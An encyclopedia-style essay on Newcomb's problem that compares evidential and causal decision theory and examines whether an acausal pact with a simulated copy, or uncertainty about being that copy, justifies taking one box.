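# Pacts with simulated copies of oneself as a reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem

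## Newcomb's problem and prediction by simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. Someone may take one or both of two boxes. One holds a small sum, and a very good predictor has already put a fortune in the other only if it expected her to take that box alone. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969, and two theories of choice give different answers. One line of thought starts from the possibility that the predictor might make its forecast by simulating the chooser. Two versions of the same person would then face the same boxes, and perhaps they could reach an unspoken understanding that both will leave the small sum, so that the predictor puts the fortune in the other box.

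### The boxes

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, the predictor forecasts her choice. If it forecasts one-boxing, it puts the million in the opaque box. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. The contents do not change after that. The chooser knows these rules and knows that the predictor has an excellent record, but she does not know what it forecast this time.

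| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which started the philosophical debate. He remarked there that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was.

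A July 1973 column in *Scientific American* brought the problem to a much larger public and drew more than 650 pages of letters. Gardner gave most of a later column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's report on them. In the first 148 letters, 89 writers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another five proposed ways to cheat, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four thought no such predictor could exist.

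### The case for one box and the case for two

The case for one box is a calculation of expected value: multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose. A chooser who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the million:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

A chooser who takes both boxes finds the million only if the predictor has slipped:

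0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) repeats the calculation for a predictor that is right with probability R. One-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

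The argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on probabilities. One option *dominates* another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. By the time the chooser acts, the million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Either way she is $1,000 better off taking both boxes, so two-boxing dominates.

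The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a chooser whose friend helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The chooser therefore knows the advice before she gets it, and might as well follow it even if the friend doesn't exist.

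Many of the letter-writers took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor, and answered that the predictor would have anticipated it. In his guest column for Gardner, Nozick pointed out that this misunderstands the two-boxer's position. The two-boxer expects to get only $1,000. She thinks that she had no way to get the million once the predictor had made its forecast, and that giving up the $1,000 would not have helped.

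### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each of the two arguments reflects a general theory of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value when each outcome is weighted by its probability given that act. The 99% calculation above is an EDT calculation, and it favors one-boxing, with an expected $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing.

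*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. Here the chooser asks what her act would bring about, and sets aside whatever it would merely reveal. Taking one box cannot put money into it. So the probability that the opaque box holds the million, call it *p*, must be the same number in both calculations:

one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

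two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for any value of *p*, but the predictor's accuracy can still affect what *p* is. A chooser who is nearly certain that she will one-box should put *p* near 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth about $990,000 and two-boxing about $991,000. A chooser who is nearly certain that she will take both boxes should put *p* near 0.01, and the figures fall to about $10,000 and $11,000. Under EDT, the chooser compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, the only fair comparison is between two figures with the same *p*, because nothing she does now can move her from one pair to the other.

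The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between *auspiciousness* and *efficacy*. One-boxing is a sign of a good outcome, while two-boxing causes a gain. Usually the same act is both the best sign and the most effective, as when a student studies for an exam. Philosophers call cases where the two differ "Newcomblike". Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both have serious defenders. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) names Horgan, Price and Ahmed among the defenders of EDT, and Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce among those of CDT.

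Nozick used an example about heredity, which he repeated for Gardner's readers, to justify ignoring good evidence about where the money is. A man knows that his father was either S or T, but not which. S carried a gene that causes both a painful disease, fatal in one's thirties, and a leaning towards scholarship. Any child of S will inherit the gene, which T did not have. The man is deciding between an academic career and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer the academic life. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father. The choice would change the man's estimate of who his father was, but not his actual parentage. Nozick concluded that a probabilistic link between act and circumstance is not enough to defeat dominance, and that the act has to influence the circumstance.

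The example is strong but not decisive. One reply on behalf of EDT is the "tickle defence", which Neal discusses for a parallel case about smoking. On this view, a man who notices his own taste for scholarship already knows what he could learn from the choice, so making it gives him no further evidence of bad news. Nozick also warned against settling a hard case simply by producing an easy one that looks like it. Whoever offers the parallel has to explain why the hard case feels less clear. One difference is that a man's parentage has nothing to do with how he reasons about his career, whereas the predictor forecasts the chooser's decision, and some ways of doing so may involve going through her reasoning beforehand.

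### How the predictor might know

The standard problem does not specify how the predictor makes its forecast. In Nozick's version for Gardner's column, the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, or it might be God. In the textbook's version, a demon scans the chooser's brain the night before. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories and forecasts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. The two standard arguments are the same for all these predictors, provided that the chooser's act does not affect the forecast.

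Simulation entered the discussion early. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979), a two-boxer and one of the architects of CDT, set out to show that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In the dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis made his case by removing the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem. The forecast need not come before the choice, he argued, so long as the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a forecast, provided that some process takes place whose result *could* support one and the million depends on that result. "The potentially predictive process par excellence," he wrote, "is simulation." One would make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of her situation, and see whether it takes its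 thousand.

Lewis thought an atom-for-atom duplicate of the chooser would do as a replica, and that a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus might too. The replica need not be very good. He averaged the probability that chooser and replica decide alike given that she takes the thousand and the probability that they decide alike given that she declines it. The two conceptions of rationality conflict whenever that average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With *r* at 0.001, this is the 0.5005 threshold again.

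Another person in a matching predicament is then a rough replica, so Lewis concludes that two prisoners can each face Newcomb's problem. Suppose each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner then plays the role of the simulation. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two were, because whether he gets the million does not depend on whether he takes the thousand. So specifying that the predictor runs a copy did not bring him any closer to one-boxing.

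Some of Gardner's correspondents wrote that they would one-box only if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem. If it had done so earlier, their deliberations could have made no difference, and they would take both boxes. Prediction by simulation makes this distinction less clear. The chooser may never have heard of the boxes when the predictor set to work, yet a simulated version of her has already weighed the arguments and reached a decision, and the predictor acted on it. (Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would be possible only by simulation, which is a separate dispute.) A simulation may also give the chooser someone to make a pact with, which a brain scan or a table of categories does not.

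### An agreement without contact

The *real chooser* is the person who will receive the money, and the *simulated copy* is the version of her that the predictor runs to make its forecast. A *pact* between them would be an agreement to follow the same rule, which is to take only the opaque box. Since they never meet or communicate, each would have to arrive at the pact by thinking about the other. The real chooser reflects that the copy has faced the same question with the same habits of mind, and that its answer determined whether the opaque box contains the million. If both follow the rule, the million is there. The copy reasons the same way, and each treats the other's expected compliance as a term of the pact.

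Writers on decision theory call this kind of arrangement *acausal*, meaning that neither party can affect the other by ordinary cause and effect. The usual setting is *acausal trade*, which EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry describes as a speculative form of cooperation in which two agents who can neither communicate nor influence each other both gain, because each predicts what the other wants and does it. The agents might be too far apart for light to travel between them. Alignment Forum's *Acausal trade* entry adds that such agents have no reputation to protect, no fear of retaliation and no outside authority to enforce the terms. Each has only its prediction of the other, which the entry compares to the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

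The word fits the pact, except that the copy's choice does have a causal effect on the real chooser's payoff, because the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty in response. But the two have no causal contact in making the bargain. The real chooser cannot encourage, reward or punish the copy, and the copy cannot check whether the real chooser keeps her side. An ordinary contract relies on such incentives and checks.

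Two questions remain. Does such a pact give the real chooser a reason to one-box beyond the reasons EDT or CDT already supply? And can either party rely on the pact when the real chooser faces a box whose contents can no longer change and a visible $1,000 beside it?

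## The pact: who the parties are and what each gains

No published work appears to set out the pact as an argument for one-boxing, so the argument has to be reconstructed from claims that different writers make for different purposes. The closest thing to a source is a passage in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay on free will and physics by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson suggests that if a predictor can reliably foresee what someone will do with the boxes, we should imagine the real chooser and the simulated copy as two entities that exist at different places and times but are "tethered together" and have common interests.

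Aaronson doesn't propose a tacit agreement between the chooser and her simulation, though two parties who share interests and can't talk to each other might well look for one. He argues instead that the chooser might herself be the simulation, in which case her decision affects the predictor by ordinary cause and effect. He says he had this idea around 2002 and later learned that Neal had independently proposed something similar.

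### The argument in steps

With the agreement added, the argument runs like this:

1. The predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box by running a simulated copy of the chooser and seeing which boxes the copy takes.
2. The real chooser and the copy reason alike from the same information, and each knows this about the other.
3. Each would rather that both of them one-box than that both of them two-box.
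4. Each can therefore work out, without any contact, that the other is weighing the rule "take only the opaque box", and can accept the rule on the understanding that the other accepts it too.
5. Someone who has accepted a rule on that understanding has a reason to follow it when the time comes to act.
6. So the real chooser has a reason to take only the opaque box.

Lewis's replica already satisfies premises 1 and 2, and Lewis would still have taken the thousand dollars. Premise 4 comes from the literature on acausal trade. According to the *Acausal trade* entry on the forum LessWrong, each agent cooperates because it expects that if it defected, the other would foresee this and defect too.

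Premise 5 is the one a two-boxer will deny, and it also uses the word "agreement" somewhat loosely. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on how agents with no causal contact might cooperate, defines a bargaining problem as a game whose players have some way of negotiating a *binding* agreement, meaning that the agreed actions follow once all the players accept it. The real chooser and the copy have no such mechanism. In acausal trade, mutual simulation is supposed to replace it, since it would let each side negotiate with the other and hold it to the terms. According to the paper, this is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

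The pact is less demanding in one way, because each party already has an excellent model of the other. But only the predictor simulates anyone, and it doesn't show either party the result. The pact therefore amounts to a pair of matching resolutions, and any force they have must come from premise 5.

Whether Premise 3 is true depends on whose money each party cares about and on whether each knows which party it is.

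### Who controls what

These are the real chooser's winnings, with the copy's choice in place of the predictor's forecast:

| | Copy takes one box | Copy takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Real chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Real chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The copy's choice changes the payoff by $1,000,000, and the real chooser's choice changes it by $1,000. Cooper and colleagues point out that when prediction works by simulation, an agent can influence either its own physical choice or the prediction, but never both. So the copy has nearly all the power over the outcome, even though it receives none of the money.

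The predictor isn't a party to the pact, because it follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the result. A reader asked why everybody assumed that it wanted to pay out as little as possible. Aaronson replied, in the comments on the November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, that a predictor with that aim would presumably leave both boxes empty.

It is less obvious that the real chooser and the copy are two parties. In the same post, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you. On that definition, one person faces the boxes twice and has nobody to make a pact with. Neal takes the other side in a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that defends one-boxing on causal grounds. He wrote that one can treat the real and simulated choosers as two people making two decisions,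 which will probably match if the predictor is good at simulation.

Neal supports this with an example in which the predictor runs three copies and goes by the majority. Suppose the real chooser and each copy independently take one box with probability *p* and both boxes otherwise. The real chooser's expected winnings are highest when *p* is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. She then occasionally gets the extra thousand while the majority of the copies still secures the million. On average, this earns her only eight cents more than always one-boxing, but Neal thinks even that gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are a single person who must always make a single choice.

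With only one copy, this trick doesn't pay. If the real chooser and the copy each take one box with probability *p*, a formula in Aaronson's post gives her expected winnings:

$1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

This rises all the way to *p* = 1. Two parties who must follow the same rule therefore do best by one-boxing every time, which is why the pact has the terms it does. They could do better only by following different rules.

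### When each party knows its role

Suppose the copy knows that it is the copy, the real chooser knows that she is real, and both want the real chooser to end up rich. Their best deal is for the copy to take one box and the real chooser to take both, which leaves her with $1,001,000. They hardly need an agreement to do this, because the copy's one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to her winnings and her two-boxing adds $1,000, regardless of what the other does.

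But then the predictor has made a mistake, since it forecast one box and she took two. At an accuracy of 99.99%, only one in 10,000 people who take both boxes can find the million. A predictor with such a record can't be running copies that know they are copies. Such a copy would have information that the real chooser lacks and that bears directly on what it should do, so its choice would no longer reliably predict hers.

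A reader of Aaronson's post proposed the unequal deal half in jest, writing that anyone who followed Aaronson's logic would assume they were only a simulation and take only the first box, so that the real version of them could have both. Aaronson answered that the simulated self takes one box so that the real self can take one box too and find a million dollars in it. He was right about how the plan would turn out, because the real chooser reasons as her copy does, so she also concludes that she is a simulation and leaves the thousand behind.

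Now suppose the copy knows its role but cares only about money that it will receive itself. It will receive none, and Neal presumes that a simulated chooser ceases to exist soon after deciding. The real chooser wants something very valuable from the copy but can give nothing in return, because the copy is gone before she has any money. Only she would gain from the pact, so she is really asking the copy for a gift.

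Ben, a LessWrong commenter, made much the same observation about a related puzzle in lsusr's *Newcomb Variant* (2023). Ben supported one-boxing as a policy but described it as a transfer of wealth from a simulated self with little time left to a real self who might enjoy the money. Ben thought the simulation didn't benefit in any case.

Such a copy also gets nothing whichever act it chooses, so the slightest goodwill towards the real chooser would lead it to take one box, and the slightest spite to take two. A promise from her wouldn't affect its choice, because the copy has no interest in whether she keeps it.

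### When neither party knows its role

A good simulation must leave the copy and the real chooser equally uncertain about which of them they are. Suppose each thinks it equally likely that she is the real chooser or the copy. If both care about the real chooser's winnings, whichever of them that is, each should average those winnings over the two roles. If each cares only about money she will receive herself, she should count her winnings in the real role and zero in the simulated one.

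| You take | The other takes | Average winnings of the real chooser | Average you will receive yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| One box | Both boxes | $500,500 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $500 |

In the row where you one-box and the other party two-boxes, you win nothing if you are real, because the copy's choice has left the opaque box empty. If you are the copy, your choice has filled the box, and the real chooser takes both boxes for $1,001,000. The real chooser's winnings average $500,500 across the two cases. A party who cares only about her own winnings gets zero in both roles, because when she is the copy, the real chooser gets the money.

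Parties who share the aim of making the real chooser rich should each take one box. One-boxing is better by $499,500 on average, whether the other party also one-boxes ($1,000,000 against $500,500) or two-boxes ($500,500 against $1,000). Neal tabulates the same averages, and the difference matches the advantage that Cooper and colleagues calculate for a causal decision theorist at even odds. Because one-boxing dominates, a party would choose it even if she were sure the other would two-box, so she doesn't need a promise from the other party. Premise 3 is true, and the conclusion follows without the pact.

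Self-interested parties, by contrast, each gain $500 on average by taking both boxes, whatever the other does ($500,500 rather than $500,000 if the other takes one box, and $500 rather than nothing if the other takes both). Yet they expect only $500 each if both take both boxes, and $500,000 each if both take one. This is Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma with every sum halved, because each party has only a half chance of being the one who gets paid. Each would gladly sign a contract that held them both to one box, but would then profit from breaking it.

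Only one of the parties will be paid, and the pact is useful to both only because neither knows whether it is the one. This uncertainty gives each the same stake in the agreement, which raises each party's expected payment from $500 to $500,000.

A pact is also very hard to enforce here. Neal describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums as Lewis's. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payment, a policy change lets each cancel the payment she authorised and send $1,000 to herself instead. Neal specifies that neither cares about the other, that they will never be in this situation again, and that neither has to fear retaliation or damage to her reputation. He concludes that each should take the $1,000.

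Self-interested copies meet all of those conditions. They resemble each other much more closely than two embezzlers would, and some philosophers think a close enough resemblance changes the answer by itself. *Can you control the past* tests the idea on a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and is located far from its perfect copy. But if the resemblance makes it rational to leave the thousand, the promise isn't the reason to leave it.

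Neal reaches the same conclusion without the table. He says that someone who wouldn't care about the real chooser if she were the copy should decide on the assumption that she is real, because if she is the copy, her decision has no effect on her own fate. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends two, for the usual reasons. The simulation leaves the old dispute unchanged. To change it, the pact would have to give a causal decision theorist a reason to pass up money that she can have whatever the other party does.

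### Whether a copy would care about the real chooser

The pact is unnecessary if the copy cares about the real chooser. If it doesn't, the two need a pact but have no way to enforce one.

Several writers avoid the question by stipulating an answer. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the contents of simulated boxes need not be fixed in advance, since whoever runs the simulation could decide them after the choice. Aaronson replied that even if you are in a simulation, your goal "by assumption" is still to maximise the expected earnings of the "you" in the real world, where boxes obey ordinary physical laws. His definition of "you" partly justifies this, because if the simulation is you, the real chooser's money is also yours, but the definition can't make the simulation want that money.

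*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes the same assumption about players who can jointly simulate the game they are in. The simulated players care about their effect on the real world, not about what happens in the simulation. A player therefore gains from defecting only in the real game, and any given player is far more likely to be in a simulation, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This reasoning would fail if the simulated players wanted something for themselves.

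*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* states the assumption more openly. The post's argument requires that an agent who knew it was a simulation would work for its real counterpart and not for its simulated self. Its author isn't sure that this is reasonable and admits that it "may be a failure point", but adds that anyone who designed a utility-maximising agent would probably want it to behave this way. That seems right as a claim about what designers want, but the copy in Newcomb's problem inherits its motives from a human being, whom nobody designed for this purpose.

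Neal argues that a simulated chooser's lack of sympathy for the real one "would seem bizarre", because the two have nearly the same thoughts and the simulated one is never sure that she isn't the real one. Her uncertainty supports this less than it seems to. If she is selfish and might be real, she has reason to protect the money she would get if she were, and on the causal view she protects it by taking both boxes. Her doubt about which one she is gives her no reason to care what happens to the real chooser if she turns out to be the copy.

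Neal also doubts that indifference is coherent. It requires an ethics that separates concern for "me" from concern for people who resemble me, perhaps very closely. Neal argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so a person with that ethics would also have to be indifferent to her future self. Since all the effects of a decision lie in the future, an egoist who doesn't care about her future self would care about none of them.

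An egoist can answer that she cares about her later self because that self will grow out of her present one and remember being her, whereas the real chooser won't remember the copy's deliberations. The copy and the real chooser both grew out of the woman the predictor examined, so they are something like sisters, and it is coherent, if unattractive, not to care about one's sister. So I don't think Neal's incoherence charge succeeds, though his first point, that indifference would be strange, is harder to answer. People usually want money for other things, such as educating a child or clearing a debt. The copy remembers the same child and the same debt as the real chooser, whose million would pay for both.

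The copy doesn't need to care very much, either. Suppose that a party who turned out to be the copy would value each dollar that the real chooser wins at some fraction *w* of a dollar of her own. At even odds, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is

½ × *w* × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000

which is positive whenever *w* is above 0.001. A copy who values the real chooser's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent should take one box whatever the other party does, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. With Newcomb's usual sums, then, the pact is useful only between people who are almost completely indifferent to their own duplicates. A larger sum in the transparent box would leave more room for it. If that box held $500,000, a copy would have to value the real chooser's money at more than half as much as her own before she could do without an agreement, and plenty of people don't feel that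 strongly about their relatives.

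## The causal view: you may be the simulation

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because she thinks nothing she does now can put money in the opaque one. If the predictor works by simulation, she can't be so sure of that. Her simulated copy also faces two boxes and wrongly believes that the predictor has already made its forecast. If she can't tell whether she is the copy, her choice may be the one that determines whether the box is filled. On this view, one-boxing needs neither a pact nor acausal influence, because she may be causing the million to be there in the ordinary way.

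*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* sets out an order of events in which no effect comes before its cause. The predictor picks a person, scans her and starts the simulation, in which it tells the copy that the forecast is complete. The copy chooses, and the predictor bases its real forecast on that choice and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The real chooser then arrives and makes her own choice, which affects only how much of the money she takes home.

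The view doesn't let a choice affect an earlier prediction, though a reader objected that it does and so is no longer CDT. The only unusual element is that the chooser doesn't know where she stands in the sequence. In reply to the objection, Neal compared her to someone who knows from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has decided yet, and he saw no reason why CDT should fail in either case.

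### Where the idea came from

Aaronson published the argument on his blog in November 2005. He had once thought the problem contradictory, and he now wanted to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. His argument starts from the fact that a chooser can base her decision on anything. He imagines one whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a counsellor named Andrew and candy bars. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee this must know about the camp and the candy bars.

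He called the predictor's task "you-complete", adapting a computer science term for a problem whose solution could be used to solve every other problem of its kind. He concluded that a predictor that can do this must be running a copy of the chooser, and that she can't show she isn't the copy. Pinching herself wouldn't help, because the copy would do the same. He told a reader that whenever you think about something relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thoughts are yours or the predictor's, though he conceded that this "gets metaphysically weird".

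Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, had the idea much earlier. By his own account, he wrote a paper on it in the 1980s, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. He eventually published it as a few paragraphs in Neal (2006), *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, which is mostly about what people can infer from their own existence and place in the world. There he warns against granting a fantastic assumption and then reasoning as if everything else were normal. He thought philosophers had done this by accepting that the predictor was almost never wrong without asking how. He argued that the only plausible way to predict so accurately was to run a simulation so detailed that it would itself be conscious, at least if the right kind of information processing is enough for a mind. Without this possibility, he would have found the argument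 for taking both boxes convincing.

Neal also answered the objection that a friend who can see into the boxes would always advise taking both. If the chooser is the copy, the friend may not exist, since the predictor may not have simulated him. If the friend does exist and understands the situation, he knows that he might be in a simulation too, so Neal thinks he would advise taking one box.

Other people found the argument independently, including a blogger called Count Iblis in December 2005 and the LessWrong poster, who had searched for earlier versions and found none. Lewis came close in 1979, when he proposed putting a replica of himself in a replica of his predicament, but he never asked how he would know that he wasn't the replica. In his August 2026 paper, Neal calls this oversight strange and says that other writers on Newcomb's problem have made it too. It is even stranger because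 Lewis was also writing in 1979 about *self-locating beliefs*, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world.

A two-boxer may object that this changes the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows that the predictor has already acted, but someone who might be the copy doesn't know this. Neal accepts that a strict reader could exclude simulation on these grounds. But that reader must then also give up any version of the problem in which the predictor simulates a conscious chooser, which is the setting that made a pact possible.

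### The calculation

Suppose that the chooser wants the real chooser to have the money whichever of the two she is, perhaps because she had always meant to give it to charity. Her advantage from one-boxing at even odds is then the million she may be adding, less the thousand she may be giving up:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the other party is equally likely to take one box or two, but the sum is the same whatever the other party does. The chooser does need a probability that she is the copy, because two-boxing is better only if she is real and so no longer dominates.

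Call that probability *c*. One-boxing is better when

*c* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which is true whenever *c* is greater than 1/1,001, or slightly less than a tenth of one percent.

| Probability of being the copy | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 1/10 | $99,100 |
| 1/100 | $9,010 |
| 1/1,001 | $0 |
| 1/10,000 | −$899.90 |

A chooser can be 99% sure that she is real and still expect to do $9,010 better by leaving the thousand.

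### How much depends on even odds

Neal assumes even odds without arguing for them. The best-known argument is in the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, where Dr. Evil learns that somebody has created a duplicate of him. Elga holds that Dr. Evil should then be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is the original. Elga derives this from a principle of indifference, under which people should divide their confidence equally between positions in the world that they can't tell apart. The real chooser and a perfect copy occupy two such positions, so each should give even odds to being the chooser or the copy.

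Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that the indifference principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because she knows the chances, while someone with no basis for any particular probability faces uncertainty. If she confidently answers "one half", she claims knowledge she lacks. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

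If Weatherson is right, the figure of $499,500 has no secure basis. But that doesn't restore the dominance argument, because one-boxing is still much better if the chooser is the copy. To justify two-boxing by the odds, she would need to be more than 99.9% sure that she is real, and having no idea which she is doesn't entitle her to that confidence. Weighting the two positions by clock time could justify it if the simulation ran more than a thousand times faster than life, but the copy would have as many thoughts about the boxes as the original, so it's hard to see why the computer's speed should matter. It would be better to argue that a simulation couldn't be conscious, in which case her having thoughts would prove that she is real.

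Neal sets aside a further possibility, which he says would be a serious one in reality, that the predictor might run the simulation with no real chooser or money. This wouldn't change the comparison, because neither choice would then earn anything. The chooser only has to compare the chance that she is real with the chance that she is a copy whose real counterpart will be paid, and she should take one box if the second is more than a thousandth of the first.

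The exact odds matter when the transparent box holds a larger sum. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin, simulates the chooser if it lands tails, and fills the opaque box at random if it lands heads. Some philosophers would keep the chance of tails at 1/2, which makes her chance of being the copy 1/4. Others would give equal weight to the three positions she might be in (real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails), which makes it 1/3. With $1,000 in the transparent box, both figures are hundreds of times higher than the threshold for taking one box. With $400,000 there, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 0.29, so she should take both boxes if her chance of being the copy is 1/4 and one box if it is 1/3.

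### Why the evidential margin is larger

EDT and CDT both favour one-boxing here, but by different amounts. Let *R* be the predictor's accuracy, which with a single copy is also the probability that the two parties choose alike. With the real chooser's winnings averaged over the two roles as before, the values under EDT are

one-boxing: *R* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *R*) × $500,500

two-boxing: *R* × $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $500,500

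The difference is $999,000 × *R*, or $989,010 for a predictor that is right 99 times in 100. The CDT margin is $499,500 at any accuracy. Neal admits that the gap might seem strange, since the theories agree about what to do.

It arises because the chooser's act is evidence about the other party. Under CDT, she counts only what her own choice brings about, and holds the other party's choice fixed. Under EDT, she also counts the good news that the other party has probably one-boxed too. Her one-boxing raises the probability of that from 1 − *R* to *R*, an increase of 2*R* − 1, and the other party's one-boxing is worth another $499,500 on average. So the EDT margin is

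$499,500 + (2*R* − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × *R*

When *R* is 0.5, her choice gives her no evidence about the other party's choice, and the EDT and CDT margins are equal. As *R* approaches 1, the EDT margin approaches twice the CDT margin.

Neal points out that there are two of "you", each of whom expects to contribute $499,500 by one-boxing. These contributions add up to $999,000, the difference between the $1,000,000 the real chooser gets if both one-box and the $1,000 she gets if both take two boxes. An observer who knew which one was the copy would credit the whole million to the copy, but neither party knows her own role, so each expects half of the combined gain.

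Since EDT and CDT agree about this predictor, the case can't show which theory is right, but Neal thinks it weakens one argument for EDT. Many people find one-boxing irresistible when the predictor is almost never wrong, and EDT's defenders treat that intuition as support for their theory. If near-perfect prediction requires simulation, a causal decision theorist can share the intuition. She would then disagree with EDT only about less accurate predictors, where Neal thinks two-boxing is right.

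### Three simulations and a majority vote

With a single simulation, the copy's choice always decides whether the predictor fills the box. If the predictor goes by a majority of three simulations, one copy's choice doesn't always decide the outcome. Neal has in mind a predictor that can't measure or reproduce a brain perfectly, so it runs several simulations with some randomness in them.

Occasional two-boxing pays here because a single copy can do it without harm. Suppose that the real chooser and all three copies each take both boxes with a small probability *e*. The real chooser gains $1,000 × *e* on average from the transparent box. She loses the million only if at least two copies take both boxes in the same round, which has a probability of about 3*e*². Her expected winnings are therefore about

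$1,000,000 + $1,000 × *e* − $3,000,000 × *e*²

This is highest when *e* is 1/6,000. She then gains about 17 cents on average from the transparent box and loses about eight from the opaque one, for a net gain of roughly eight cents.

So the best shared rule need not be "always choose the same option", and a pact between these four should allow each of them to take the second box occasionally. The best pact depends on how the predictor uses its copies.

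Nozick's original statement of the problem blocks this, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal sees no good reason for this restriction. He argues that nobody would take seriously a version in which the predictor left the box empty whenever the chooser used logarithms, and that randomising is a common strategy in games.

A party to this arrangement has no outside view of it, so Neal also checks whether she would want to follow the rule. There are three copies and one real chooser, so she thinks it 75% likely that she is a copy. Even then, her choice matters only if the other two copies split. If each of them takes one box with probability *p*, a split has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the advantage of one-boxing is

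¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983, which is again the best rule. A party who expects the others to follow that rule is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, so she has no reason to depart from it herself. If she expected the others to take one box more often than that, she would prefer to take both, and if she expected them to do so less often, she would prefer to take one.

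If the others always take one box, however, the formula gives −$250. She is 75% sure of being a copy, far more than 1/1,001, but she should still take both boxes, because one vote can't change the majority when all the others agree. The causal argument therefore requires a reasonable chance that she is a copy whose choice makes a difference, not just a high chance that she is a copy.

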